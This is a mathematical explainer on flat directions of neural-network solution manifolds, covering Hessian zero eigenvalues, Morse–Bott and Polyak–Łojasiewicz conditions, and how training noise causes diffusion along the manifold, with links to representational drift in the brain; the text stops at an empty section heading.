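# Flat directions on solution manifolds in neural network training

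## Why a network has many equally good solutions, and what noise does to them

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output using adjustable numbers called parameters, most of which are weights on the connections between its units. Many different parameter settings can do a task equally well. Often these settings form a *solution manifold*, which is a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional shape whose points all reach the same minimal error. (For learning rules that do not minimise any error, the term covers a smooth set of stable resting points.) Directions along the manifold are called flat because moving along them does not change the error. A network that keeps learning under noise can therefore move far along the manifold while its performance stays the same. Machine-learning researchers care about this motion because it affects which of the equally good solutions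 training reaches. Neuroscientists care because the brain's response to a familiar stimulus can change over weeks while behaviour does not, and movement among equivalent solutions is one candidate explanation.

### Training as the movement of a point

The values of a network's D parameters define a point in D-dimensional space, with one axis per parameter. The *loss* measures how badly the network does at that point, for example by the squared difference between output and target, averaged over the data. The *gradient* is the vector of the loss's slopes along the axes, which points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step in the opposite direction, subtracting the gradient times a small number, the *learning rate*, from the parameters.

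Computing the gradient over all the data takes a lot of computation, so *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) estimates it from one example or a small random batch. The estimate is right on average, but each step has an error, called *sampling noise*, that depends on which examples were drawn. In *online learning*, the examples arrive one at a time from an unending stream and training never stops, so it is the natural setting for comparisons with an animal. Many training recipes also include *weight decay*, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which pulls every weight towards zero.

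A network with only two weights can have a solution manifold. Suppose the network multiplies its input x by b to get the activity of one hidden unit, then multiplies that by a, so that the output is y = abx. If the target is y = x, any pair (a, b) with ab = 1 fits the target exactly, including (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1). These pairs form a hyperbola in the plane of a and b.

At each point of the curve there is a *tangent direction*, which stays on the curve to first order, and a *normal direction* at right angles to it. Here the tangent is (a, −b) and the normal is (b, a). From (1, 1), changing each weight by 0.1 gives (1.1, 0.9) along the tangent, with product 0.99, and (1.1, 1.1) along the normal, with product 1.21. If the loss is half the squared error and the inputs have an average square of 1, the tangent step raises the loss by 0.00005 and the normal step raises it by 0.022, more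 than 400 times as much. Halving the steps reduces the tangent increase sixteenfold and the normal increase only about fourfold. The Hessian (the matrix of the loss's second derivatives) has eigenvalue zero along the tangent.

### Surplus parameters

One source of such sets is having more parameters than equations. Fitting one example exactly puts one equation on the parameters of a single-output network, and each independent equation removes one dimension, so D parameters and n independent equations leave D − n free dimensions. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) proves this for any architecture whose output varies smoothly with its parameters, though the data may need an arbitrarily small change to put the surfaces defined by the equations in general position. A network with several outputs must satisfy one equation per output for each example. If the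 equations are independent, a network with 10,000 parameters that fits 1,000 examples keeps 9,000 free dimensions with one output and none with ten.

This does not guarantee that an exact fit exists. Cooper proved that one does for feedforward networks with a certain kind of smooth activation function (the function each unit applies to its summed input), if the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are examples. Real networks are usually narrower. In a follow-up, *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020), Cooper expects exact solutions to appear at much smaller widths but does not prove that they do.

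Fitting n examples reduces the dimension of the solution set by n only if the examples give independent equations. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) states the condition exactly: at every solution, the gradients of the network's outputs on the n examples must be linearly independent. In the two-weight network, a thousand examples of y = x all give the same equation, ab = 1, so they remove only one dimension and leave one. Counting examples also fails when the data contain errors that no parameter setting can fit, or when the data stream never ends. A flat direction then has to come from a parameter change that leaves the output the same for every input the stream can deliver.

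### Symmetry

Symmetries allow the weights to change without changing the output. For example, a two-layer linear network with weight matrices U and W has hidden activity Ux and output WUx. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W with WQ and U with Q⁻¹U changes the hidden activity to Q⁻¹Ux but leaves the output the same for every x, because WQQ⁻¹Ux = WUx. Since Q can be arbitrarily close to the identity matrix, the weight change can be arbitrarily small, and small changes add up to a continuous path. In the two-weight network, Q is a single number q, which turns a into aq and b into b/q.

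The number of flat directions a symmetry provides depends heavily on the activation function. Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2022) calculated this number in *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow*. For a linear network whose hidden layer is at least as wide as its input and output, it equals the number of weights minus the number of entries in the product WU. A network with ten inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs therefore has 200 weights and 100 flat dimensions. This agrees with the counting argument, because the task fixes only the 100 entries of WU.

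ReLU units, which output their summed input if it is positive and zero otherwise, allow much less. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged. This gives one flat dimension per hidden unit, or ten in the network of 200 weights. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2026) gives the rule for a single unit with weights w₁ and w₂ whose activation function grows as the c-th power of its input. The flat direction is (w₁, −cw₂), which for c = 1 is tangent to the hyperbola. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections, or flipping the signs of all weights into and out of a unit with the tanh activation function, also preserves the output. But these changes jump from one point to another, so they give no flat direction.

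The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) attributes a significant portion of the redundancy in modern networks to symmetry. This seems to overstate symmetry's role in ReLU networks with little data, at least if redundancy is measured by counting dimensions. If the network of 200 weights fits five examples exactly, the examples impose 50 equations and leave 150 free dimensions (away from the kinks of the ReLU function). Rescaling accounts for ten of these dimensions.

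Attention heads, which a transformer language model uses to relate the words of a text to one another, are closer to the linear case. The query and key matrices enter as a product, and so do the value and output matrices, so each pair has its own invertible Q. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) showed in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that rotary position encoding, now common in large models, breaks most of the query-key symmetry. It inserts a rotation between the query and key matrices. The rotation depends on the distance between the two words, and only a Q that commutes with the rotations for all distances still cancels. A head of dimension 64 has 8,192 flat dimensions without rotary encoding and 4,160 with it, however much training data is used.

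Weight decay removes some flat directions, because most choices of Q change the sum of the squared weights and therefore the penalty. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, studied a linear network that learns to reproduce its input under weight decay. In that network, only orthogonal Q (rotations and reflections) still lead from one solution to another. With n inputs and p hidden units, the solution manifold has np − n(n+1)/2 dimensions. For n = p = 1 the dimension is zero, and the hyperbola shrinks to two isolated points with a = b. Adding a second hidden unit raises the dimension to one, and the solutions form a circle. For a ReLU unit, weight decay removes the rescaling direction altogether, since only one ratio of incoming to outgoing weights minimises the penalty. An attention head with rotary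 encoding would keep 2,048 of its 4,160 flat dimensions, all of them rotations. Whether a real network has exactly flat directions thus depends on the training recipe as well as the architecture.

### A particle on a spring and a free particle

Suppose we train the two-weight network without weight decay, starting from weights (1, 1) with a learning rate of 0.05. After every update, we add a random number with standard deviation 0.01 to each weight. This *synaptic noise* does not depend on the data.

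In the normal direction, the loss rises on both sides of the curve, and the average update removes about a tenth of any displacement. This pull toward the curve is the *restoring force*. Random kicks keep pushing the weights away, and the two effects balance at a typical distance of about 0.023, which stays the same however long training continues. A particle tied to a spring and jostled by its surroundings moves in the same way. Mathematicians call this motion an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. Below, *fluctuation* means this kind of bounded deviation.

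Along the tangent, nothing undoes a kick, so the kicks add up. Because they point either way at random, the distance grows slowly, to about 0.1 after 100 updates and 0.2 after 400. The square of the distance, averaged over many runs, grows in proportion to time. This is *diffusion*, the Brownian motion of a free particle. The *diffusion coefficient* is half the growth in mean squared displacement per update, here 0.00005. Over longer distances, the curve bends and the valley around it changes width, which can give the motion a preferred direction.

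In the two-weight network, sampling noise never pushes the weights along (a, −b), because the gradient for any single example is a multiple of (b, a). But Pashakhanloo and Koulakov found that sampling noise can cause diffusion in their larger linear network. There, the push along the manifold is zero on the manifold itself and grows with the distance from it, so fluctuations in the normal directions drive diffusion in the tangent directions.

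Both particles are idealisations of SGD. Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* that changing the batch changes the whole loss surface, including its curvature, whereas the usual theory assumes a fixed surface and a random force. They give a one-dimensional example in which, for some learning rates, the usual theory predicts a bounded spread but the spread under actual SGD grows exponentially. The broad division still held in their experiments. In a small language model, parameters stayed confined in sharply curved directions and kept spreading in nearly flat ones for as long as the measurements lasted. The nearly flat directions may still confine the parameters over longer times, because a very weak spring takes a long time to have a visible effect.

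### Two meanings of "drift"

In neuroscience, drift is a lasting change in neural activity. The introduction to *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* gives the standard example, from work by Driscoll and colleagues on mice in a T-shaped maze. The mice could already do the task almost perfectly, yet neurons in their posterior parietal cortex gradually came to respond to different places in the maze. A decoder fitted to one day's activity did worse on more distant days. In *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, Micou and O’Leary (2026) define drift as cumulative change that learning and behaviour cannot fully account for, excluding noise that averages out. Drift in this sense may or may not have a direction.

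Physicists and probability theorists use "drift" for the systematic part of a motion, as opposed to its random part. Li and colleagues use it this way when they contrast a random walk with a deterministic drift. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, who come from neuroscience, use "drift" for what a physicist would call diffusion without drift. Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024) describe both kinds in *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, calling them "directed drift" and "null drift". Usage also varies within neuroscience. Ratzon and colleagues count a slow decline in the number of active neurons as drift, while Micou and O'Leary exclude changes that make the code more efficient.

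From here on, "drift" means only representational drift, which is a lasting change in the internal activity that a stimulus evokes while performance stays stable. We call systematic movement of the parameters along a solution manifold *directed motion*, and we still call undirected movement diffusion.

Parameters can change without causing any drift in neural activity. Natrajan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *Stability through plasticity*, model a layer of neurons that must respond correctly to a fixed set of input patterns. If 100 input neurons feed each cell and there are ten patterns, the cell's incoming weights can change in 90 independent directions without altering its activity in response to any of the patterns. Of the remaining weight changes, only some alter the activity but keep the layer's response the same, and an experimenter who records activity sees drift only from these.

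Exact calculations in linear networks and simple learning rules can show what sets the speed of diffusion, and simulations can test whether the answer still holds with nonlinear units and realistic data. Measurements in trained deep networks can show whether parameters spread along nearly flat directions. Recordings from animals reveal activity but not the synaptic weights behind it, so they can test whether the theory fits the data but cannot rule out other causes.

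## Proof that tangent directions have zero Hessian eigenvalues

In the two-weight network, random kicks along the curve ab = 1 added up because nothing pushed the weights back. The same is true of small kicks along any smooth solution manifold, as we can show using the Hessian.

### The Hessian and the restoring force

The entry in row i and column j of the Hessian H is the second derivative of the loss L with respect to parameters i and j, so it measures how fast component i of the gradient changes as parameter j changes. A small displacement δ of the parameters therefore changes the gradient by approximately Hδ.

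An eigenvector of H is a nonzero vector v that H only scales, so that Hv = λv, and the number λ is its eigenvalue. Because H is symmetric, its eigenvalues are real, and it has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another.

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so moving a small distance t along a Hessian eigenvector with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by about λt²/2 and produces a gradient of about λt along that eigenvector. Gradient descent with learning rate η then removes a fraction of about ηλ of the displacement at each step. The eigenvalue acts like the stiffness of a spring, and when it is zero there is no restoring force proportional to the displacement. Negative eigenvalues cannot occur at a minimum, because the loss would decrease along their eigenvectors.

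### The proof

Take a point θ on the solution manifold and a tangent direction v. There is a smooth curve γ(t) that stays on the manifold and passes through θ at t = 0 with velocity v. Every point of this curve is a minimum, so the gradient is zero all along it:

∇L(γ(t)) = 0 for every t.

The left side never changes, so its derivative with respect to t is zero. By the chain rule, that derivative is the Hessian times the velocity of the curve:

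H(γ(t)) γ′(t) = 0.

At t = 0 this becomes Hv = 0, so v is an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue zero. An m-dimensional manifold has m independent tangent directions at each point, so H has at least m zero eigenvalues there. *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima* (Rebjock and Boumal, 2024) gives the same argument in one sentence.

The proof requires the gradient to be zero everywhere on the curve, and constant loss alone does not guarantee this. For example, L = (x² + y²)/2 is constant on the unit circle, but its gradient there is not zero, and its Hessian is the identity matrix, whose eigenvalues are both 1. The points on the curve need not be minima, so the proof holds for a curve of saddle points too. It also covers learning rules that don't follow the gradient of a loss, if the average update replaces the gradient and its Jacobian replaces H.

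### The two-weight network

For L = (ab − 1)²/2, the gradient is ((ab − 1)b, (ab − 1)a). The Hessian H has diagonal entries b² and a², and both off-diagonal entries are 2ab − 1. On the curve ab = 1, the rows of H are therefore (b², 1) and (1, a²).

Multiplying H by the tangent vector (a, −b) gives (ab² − b, a − a²b). Both entries contain the factor ab − 1, which is zero on the solution manifold, so the tangent vector is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0. The normal vector (b, a) is the other eigenvector, with eigenvalue a² + b². The eigenvalues are 0 and 2 at a = b = 1, and 0 and 4.25 at a = 2, b = 1/2.

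At the earlier learning rate of 0.05, an average update removes 10% of a normal displacement at (1, 1) and about 21% at (2, 1/2). At (10, 0.1), the tangent direction still has zero curvature, but the normal eigenvalue is 100.01. The average update there overshoots, multiplying a normal displacement by about −4, so gradient descent leaves the neighbourhood of a perfect solution.

The loss can change along a straight line even if the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue in that direction. The tangent step from (1, 1) raised the loss slightly because the curve bends away from the tangent line. At (1 + t, 1 − t) the loss is t⁴/2, which has a second derivative of zero at t = 0.

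The zero eigenvalue becomes nonzero just off the curve. At (1.1, 1.1), just outside it, the eigenvalues are 2.63 and −0.21, and at (0.9, 0.9), just inside, they are 1.43 and 0.19. One eigenvalue is negative at (1.1, 1.1) because a step along (1, −1) brings the product closer to 1, which lowers the loss. Noise keeps a network slightly off its manifold during training, so measured spectra should contain small eigenvalues of both signs instead of exact zeros.

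### Zero eigenvalues without a manifold

The converse of the theorem is false. The function x² + y⁴ has a single minimum, at the origin, where its Hessian has eigenvalue 2 in the x direction and 0 in the y direction. No solution manifold runs along y, despite the zero eigenvalue. Gradient descent still moves y back toward zero, but the gradient in y is proportional to y³, so it is extremely weak near the minimum. At a learning rate of 0.05, an update removes 10% of any displacement in x, but only 0.2% of a displacement of 0.1 in y and 0.002% of a displacement of 0.01.

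Under the same synaptic noise as in the two-weight network, x shows the same bounded fluctuation as motion across the curve at (1, 1). Motion in y is hard to distinguish from free diffusion for the first few dozen updates, but its spread eventually stops growing at about 0.10. A zero eigenvalue alone therefore does not show that diffusion is unlimited. One also has to know that the direction is tangent to a set of solutions, or watch the motion for long enough.

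The function x²y² fails in another way. It is zero on both axes, which cross at the origin. At a point (x, 0) away from the origin, the Hessian has eigenvalue 0 along the axis and 2x² across it, as expected. But the second eigenvalue shrinks to zero towards the origin, where H is the zero matrix. Every direction there is a zero mode, including the diagonal, along which the loss rises as the fourth power of the displacement. The two-weight network has a loss of this shape, a²b²/2, when it has to output zero for every input.

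### The Morse–Bott property and its equivalents

The *Morse–Bott property* rules out these failures. A minimum has this property if the nearby minima with the same loss form a smooth manifold whose tangent space equals the null space of the Hessian H (the set of all v with Hv = 0). The eigenvalues in the normal directions are then all at least some μ > 0. *Sharper Convergence Rates for Nonconvex Optimisation via Reduction Mappings* (Markou, Ajanthan and Gould, 2025) uses the term "solution manifold" only for sets with this property.

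Feng and Yuan (2026) point out in *Optimal local linear convergence of Nesterov's accelerated gradient method for C^2 functions* that the smallest and largest normal eigenvalues change continuously along such a manifold. On a small enough patch, they stay between fixed positive bounds, so the loss curves upward in every normal direction, though the curvature may vary from point to point.

Optimisation research more often relies on three inequalities that do not involve a manifold. Here f* is the minimal loss, and "distance" means the distance to the nearest minimiser. Each inequality must hold with some constant μ > 0 throughout a neighbourhood of the minimum.

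| Condition | Inequality | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PŁ) | f − f* ≤ (gradient norm)² / 2μ | Wherever the loss is above its minimum, there is a slope, and a higher loss means a steeper slope |
| Error bound | μ × distance ≤ gradient norm | The slope grows at least in proportion to the distance |
| Quadratic growth | f − f* ≥ μ × distance² / 2 | The loss rises at least as fast as a parabola |

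Both counterexamples violate all three conditions. At (0, y), the loss x² + y⁴ equals y⁴, which falls below any positive multiple of y² as y approaches 0. The same argument applies to x²y², which equals y⁴ on the diagonal x = y.

Rebjock and Boumal proved that, for twice continuously differentiable functions, the three inequalities and the Morse–Bott property are equivalent near a minimum. Surprisingly, an inequality about gradients implies that the set of minima is smooth. Suppose the PŁ condition holds and H has a positive eigenvalue λ at some minimiser. A small displacement t along its eigenvector raises the loss by λt²/2 and creates a gradient of size λt. Substituting these into the PŁ inequality gives λ ≥ μ, so H has no positive eigenvalues below μ.

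Eigenvalues change continuously from point to point, and along the minimisers none can pass through the gap between μ and zero. All nearby minimisers therefore have the same number of positive eigenvalues, say d. (This already excludes a crossing, where H would be zero at one point and have an eigenvalue of at least μ right beside it.)

Rebjock and Boumal then considered the d components of the gradient along the corresponding eigenvectors at one minimiser. The points where these components vanish form a smooth manifold with d fewer dimensions than the parameter space, and this manifold contains all nearby minimisers. Under the PŁ condition, the rest of the gradient is much smaller than these d components. Where they vanish, the whole gradient therefore also vanishes, and the point is a minimiser. The manifold is thus the same as the set of nearby minimisers.

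PŁ implies each of the other conditions with the same μ, though the neighbourhood may shrink. Going from Morse–Bott to quadratic growth, from quadratic growth to the error bound, or from the error bound to PŁ can lower μ, but the loss becomes arbitrarily small as the neighbourhood shrinks. For example, the squared gradient norm of the two-weight network is 2(a² + b²)L, so the PŁ constant for a neighbourhood is the smallest value of a² + b² in it. At (1, 1) the normal eigenvalue is 2, but the PŁ constant is about 1.73 for the disc of radius 0.1 around that point and 1.97 for the disc of radius 0.01.

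Two continuous derivatives are essential. The function x²y²/(x² + y²), set to zero at the origin, has only one, and it satisfies the PŁ condition although its minimisers form a cross. Another of Rebjock and Boumal's examples, 2x² + x² sin(1/√|x|), grows quadratically from its minimum at zero but has other, higher local minima arbitrarily close to it. The gradient is zero at each of them, so the PŁ condition and the error bound both fail. The loss of a ReLU network has kinks wherever a unit switches on or off for some training example, so the equivalence applies only between the kinks.

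### Local and global conditions

The results above hold near one solution. Boumal, Criscitiello and Rebjock (2026) showed in *Smooth, globally Polyak–Łojasiewicz functions are nonlinear least-squares* that if a function f has derivatives of every order and satisfies the PŁ condition with one constant μ over the whole parameter space, then it equals its minimum plus a sum of squares, f = f* + φ₁² + … + φₖ². Here k is the number of normal directions, and the gradients of φ₁ to φₖ are linearly independent everywhere. The set of minimisers is a smooth, connected manifold that can contract continuously to a point within itself, so it can be a line but not a circle or a cylinder. If the set is bounded, it must be a single point.

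This theorem shows why the global condition should not be assumed for neural networks, where it can easily fail. The hyperbola ab = 1 has two separate branches, and the loss has a saddle between them, at a = b = 0, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not minimal. The theorem also excludes the circle of solutions that appears with weight decay and a second hidden unit, and the bounded solution manifolds of larger linear networks under weight decay.

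In *Smooth globally PŁ functions are nonlinear least-squares* (2026), Sontag obtained the same structure from a weaker "semiglobal" condition, in which μ may shrink as the loss increases. Quadratic growth is certain only near the minimisers. A standard form of logistic regression, for instance, satisfies this condition even though its gradient stays bounded while its loss grows without limit. But the condition still requires every stationary point to be a minimiser, so it does not cover the two-weight network either. The local theorem is the useful one for studying how parameters move along a solution manifold.

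### The rank of the network's Jacobian

Whether a network has the Morse–Bott property depends on how its outputs respond to its parameters. Consider a single-output network with D parameters, trained on n examples. The Jacobian of its outputs, J, is the matrix with n rows and D columns whose i-th row is the gradient of the output fᵢ on example i. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, the Hessian is

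H = JᵀJ + Σ (fᵢ − yᵢ) ∇²fᵢ,

where yᵢ is the target. At an exact fit the errors are zero and only JᵀJ remains. If Hv = 0, then vᵀJᵀJv, the squared length of Jv, is zero, and so Jv = 0. The zero modes are therefore exactly the parameter changes that leave all n outputs unchanged to first order, and the number of positive eigenvalues equals the rank of J. With weight decay, or with errors that no parameter setting can remove, other terms contribute and J alone may not settle the count.

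Under the independence condition of Li and colleagues, J has rank n, so H has D − n zero eigenvalues. The tangent directions of the (D − n)-dimensional solution manifold account for all of them, so the Morse–Bott property holds. Cooper also proved this eigenvalue count, and *Approximation and interpolation of deep neural networks* (2023) applies it to shallow networks. The independence condition holds exactly when the n × n matrix JJᵀ, known as the neural tangent kernel, is invertible.

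The Morse–Bott property does not require full rank. Rebjock and Boumal show that constant rank near the solution is enough. If the rank is r throughout a neighbourhood, the manifold has D − r dimensions and the property holds. In the two-weight network, the thousand examples of y = x reduce to a single equation, and the Jacobian has rank 1 everywhere except at the origin. The origin is not a solution of that task, so the rank is constant near every solution. When the target is zero, the origin is a solution and the condition fails there, because the rank drops where the two axes of solutions cross. Linear networks also lack full rank in general, because they cannot fit arbitrary data, but a theorem in *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates* (2024) shows that they still have exactly as many zero eigenvalues as their solution manifold has dimensions.

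ReLU networks are less regular. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues, 2022) studies the highest rank J can reach at a given parameter setting, over all finite sets of inputs. Rescaling removes one dimension per hidden unit, so this rank is at most the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer reaches this bound in some region of parameter space. Experiments in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) illustrate the same count in fully connected, convolutional and residual networks.

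In other regions the rank is lower. Grigsby and colleagues give the example of a network with one input, two hidden ReLU units and a ReLU output unit, which has seven parameters. In one region, five numbers determine the network's function: two bend points, two slopes and an offset. That leaves two flat dimensions, one for each hidden unit. In another region, one hidden unit's only effect is to make the output unit's input more negative where the output is already zero, so it does not affect the function. Two numbers then determine the function, and five dimensions are flat.

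Inactive units have a similar effect. If a hidden unit outputs zero for every input, and still does after any small change to the parameters, all the columns of J for its weights are zero. A unit with ten incoming weights, a bias and ten outgoing weights then contributes 21 flat directions instead of one. Grigsby and colleagues calculated a lower bound on the probability that a network has at least one such unit when its weights and biases are drawn at random from a distribution symmetric about zero. For ten layers of ten units, the probability is at least 4%. For twenty layers of twenty units, the bound falls below 0.02%, though the true probability may be much higher. In the experiments in *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023), deeper networks of the same width were less likely to reach the maximal rank.

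Flat directions beyond rescaling can also occur when a network has no unused units. Grillo and Montúfar constructed a whole region of parameter settings with such directions, where removing any unit would change the function. Deng and colleagues proved that, within a broad class of transformations, only rescaling and reordering units preserve the function throughout parameter space. The extra flat directions are therefore features of particular regions, not additional symmetries of the whole network.

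A rank below this maximum does not necessarily worsen the fit to a training set, or even lower the rank on that set. A network with far more parameters than examples can have many inactive units and still have n independent output gradients. Grillo and Montúfar cite a result by Karhadkar and colleagues that, in mildly overparameterised networks, J has rank n in most of the regions between kinks. J has rank below n if, in a network without skip connections, every unit in one layer is inactive on the same two examples. The later layers then receive identical input for both examples, so the two output gradients are equal.

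Within a region where a unit is inactive on every training example, the rank can still be constant. The solution manifold is then smooth but has more dimensions than the usual count suggests. The Morse–Bott property fails at the edge of the region, where the unit begins to respond to a training example. Parameters that diffuse along the unit's flat directions can reach this edge, and a restoring force may appear beyond it.

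## Theory of small noise: bounded fluctuation across the manifold, diffusion along it

How fast the parameters spread along the solution manifold depends mainly on whether any of the noise points along the manifold.

### Splitting an update into normal and tangent parts

We can write an SGD update as −ηg, where g, the gradient for one example, is the average gradient plus an error e. Near the manifold, the average gradient is H times the displacement from the nearest solution. Let ρₖ be the displacement along a normal eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λₖ, and let τ be the position along a tangent direction. If eₖ and e∥ are the parts of the error in these two directions, one update gives

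new ρₖ = (1 − ηλₖ)ρₖ − ηeₖ

new τ = τ − ηe∥

The normal and tangent directions differ only in the factor 1 − ηλₖ, which shrinks a normal displacement at every update. In the tangent direction λₖ is zero, so the factor is 1.

Pashakhanloo and Koulakov use a continuous version of these equations, in which one update takes η units of time:

dθ_N = −Hθ_N dt + √η C_N dB

dθ_T = √η C_T dB′

Here θ_N and θ_T are the normal and tangent displacements. B and B′ are independent Brownian motions, the limits of random walks with many tiny steps. C_N and C_T are the normal and tangent parts of the square root of the noise covariance. The factor √η appears because n updates take time nη and add variance nη² times the noise covariance, so the variance added per unit of time is η times that covariance.

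*Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (Pashakhanloo, 2025) extends this pair of equations to learning rules that do not follow the gradient of a loss. For these rules, a Jacobian replaces H. If it is not symmetric, its normal and tangent eigenvectors may not be orthogonal, in which case separating the normal and tangent components requires oblique projections.

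### The size and duration of fluctuations

The normal equation describes the particle on a spring. To find how far it typically strays, suppose that training has gone on long enough for the spread to settle. We multiply the update equations for two normal directions, k and l, and average the result (angle brackets denote averages). A new error is independent of the current displacement, so the mixed terms vanish and

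⟨ρₖρₗ⟩ = (1 − ηλₖ)(1 − ηλₗ)⟨ρₖρₗ⟩ + η²⟨eₖeₗ⟩.

Solving for ⟨ρₖρₗ⟩ and dropping a term of order η² from the denominator gives the stationary covariance:

⟨ρₖρₗ⟩ = η⟨eₖeₗ⟩ / (λₖ + λₗ).

For a single direction, this gives a variance of η⟨eₖ²⟩/2λₖ, so halving the learning rate halves the variance. The dropped term is small unless the steps are large. For the two-weight network at (1, 1), where ηλ was 0.1, it changes the variance by 5%.

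Without noise, a normal displacement falls to about 37% of its initial size after 1/(ηλ) updates. This relaxation time, which was ten updates in the two-weight network, also sets how long a kick in that direction affects the weights.

The formula guarantees larger fluctuations in flatter directions only if the noise is equally strong in all directions. Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, cite several studies of image-recognition networks in which the noise covariance was roughly proportional to the Hessian. If ⟨eₖ²⟩ = cλₖ for some constant c, the eigenvalue cancels and the variance is ηc/2 in every normal direction, though flatter directions take longer to reach it.

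### Why nothing remembers the starting place

For a tangent direction, the variance formula divides by zero, so no stationary spread exists. A point displaced along the manifold is also a minimum, with the same loss as the starting point and zero average gradient. The next update depends only on the current parameters, so it does not tend to return them to their earlier position.

If successive errors are independent, the mean squared displacement after t updates is tη²⟨e∥²⟩. The diffusion coefficient is therefore D = η²⟨e∥²⟩/2.

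### A ring of minima

A loss with a ring-shaped valley shows both kinds of motion. Let r be the distance from the origin in a plane, and let the loss be

L = (r² − 1)²/4.

The minima of the loss form the circle r = 1. The radial slope is r³ − r and the radial curvature is 3r² − 1, so the Hessian's eigenvalues on the circle are 2 across it and 0 along it. We set η = 0.01 and add synaptic noise with a standard deviation of s = 0.001 per update in each direction.

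Each update removes 2% of a radial displacement, so the relaxation time is 50 updates. With s² in place of η²⟨e²⟩, the variance is s²/(2ηλ) = 0.000025 and the typical radial deviation is 0.005. This deviation is no larger after a million updates than after a few hundred.

The angle changes by about 0.001 radians per update in a random direction, so the diffusion coefficient D is 5 × 10⁻⁷ squared radians per update. After t updates, the angle has typically moved by 0.001√t radians, which is 0.1 radians after 10,000 updates and 1 radian, or 57 degrees, after a million. By then the parameters have typically moved about 200 times as far around the ring as they stray from it, while the loss has stayed at about 0.000025.

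A kick of 0.001 along the tangent lands about 0.0000005 outside the circle, and the radial force pulls the point back. Li and colleagues show that, for noise that is equally strong in all directions, the limiting process is Brownian motion on the manifold, which includes this correction, plus a push towards places where the product of the positive eigenvalues is smaller. On the ring that product is 2 everywhere, so there is no push. On the hyperbola ab = 1 the product is a² + b², so the same noise also causes drift towards smaller values of a² + b².

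### How diffusion depends on the learning rate

If the error at points on the manifold has a component tangent to it, D grows as η². For example, suppose half of the examples have the loss x²/2 + y and the other half x²/2 − y. The average loss is x²/2, so every point on the y axis is a solution, but each example still moves y up or down by η. Then D = η²/2, and halving the learning rate makes diffusion four times slower.

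This scaling applies to noise that enters through the gradient. Noise added directly to the weights need not depend on the learning rate. In the ring, for example, D is s²/2 for any η. Pashakhanloo gives synaptic noise a variance proportional to η, which makes D proportional to η as well.

Sampling noise often has no component tangent to the manifold. If moving along the manifold leaves the loss unchanged on every example, and not only on average, then each example's gradient is perpendicular to that movement. This is the case when the manifold comes from a symmetry of the network. It is also the case for label noise in a regression that the network fits exactly, where Li and colleagues show that the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian and is therefore zero in every tangent direction. In the networks Pashakhanloo studied, sampling noise never had a tangent component.

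Diffusion can then still arise from the sideways push that examples give slightly off the manifold. To first order, this tangent part of the gradient is Gρ, where ρ is the normal displacement and G is a number that depends on the example. G averages to zero because the average gradient has no tangent part to first order, as *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) also proves for sets of zero-loss solutions. The mean squared step along the manifold is therefore η²⟨G²⟩⟨ρ²⟩. With a single normal direction, ⟨ρ²⟩ is η⟨e²⟩/2λ, so

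D = η²⟨G²⟩⟨ρ²⟩/2 = η³⟨G²⟩⟨e²⟩/4λ.

The third power of η arises because the noise has to act twice. It first pushes the parameters off the manifold, and the variance of this fluctuation contributes one factor of η. It then pushes them along the manifold, which contributes two more. A displacement normal to the manifold lasts for many updates, but the steps along the manifold remain uncorrelated because G changes with each example.

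We can show how slow this is by replacing the synaptic noise in the ring example. For each example, we draw a random vector z with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate, and add (r − 1) times the outward component of z to the loss. This term is zero everywhere on the ring, so there it pushes only inwards or outwards. The radial kicks have a standard deviation of 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, as before, and the radial deviation is again 0.005. The sideways kicks are scaled by r − 1, so they are typically 0.000005. D falls to about 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹, 40,000 times less than with synaptic noise, and the angle needs about 40 billion updates to wander 1 radian. Doubling the learning rate would make the angle diffuse eight times faster.

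The η² scaling has firmer support than the η³ scaling. Li and colleagues prove a theorem about SGD over a number of updates proportional to 1/η², as η goes to zero. The theorem covers the η² case because noise with a component tangent to the manifold moves the parameters a finite distance in that time. Under the η³ law, the mean squared displacement after 1/η² updates is proportional to η and vanishes in the limit. It becomes noticeable only after about 1/η³ updates, which is beyond the theorem's range. The η³ law rests on the approximate derivation above, which Pashakhanloo and Koulakov carried out for a whole network and checked against simulations.

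If the network fits every example exactly and there is no other noise, the weights stop moving. Each example's gradient is then zero at a solution, so e is zero in every direction. For example, in the two-weight network trained on y = x, every update is proportional to ab − 1. With a small enough learning rate, ab approaches 1, the updates shrink to zero, and the weights settle at one point on the hyperbola.

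Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, distinguish random label errors that are redrawn each time from errors that are made once and then kept fixed. Redrawn errors keep the network moving because they produce nonzero gradients even when it fits the original labels perfectly. A large enough network can fit fixed errors exactly and stop.

### Zero and nearly zero eigenvalues

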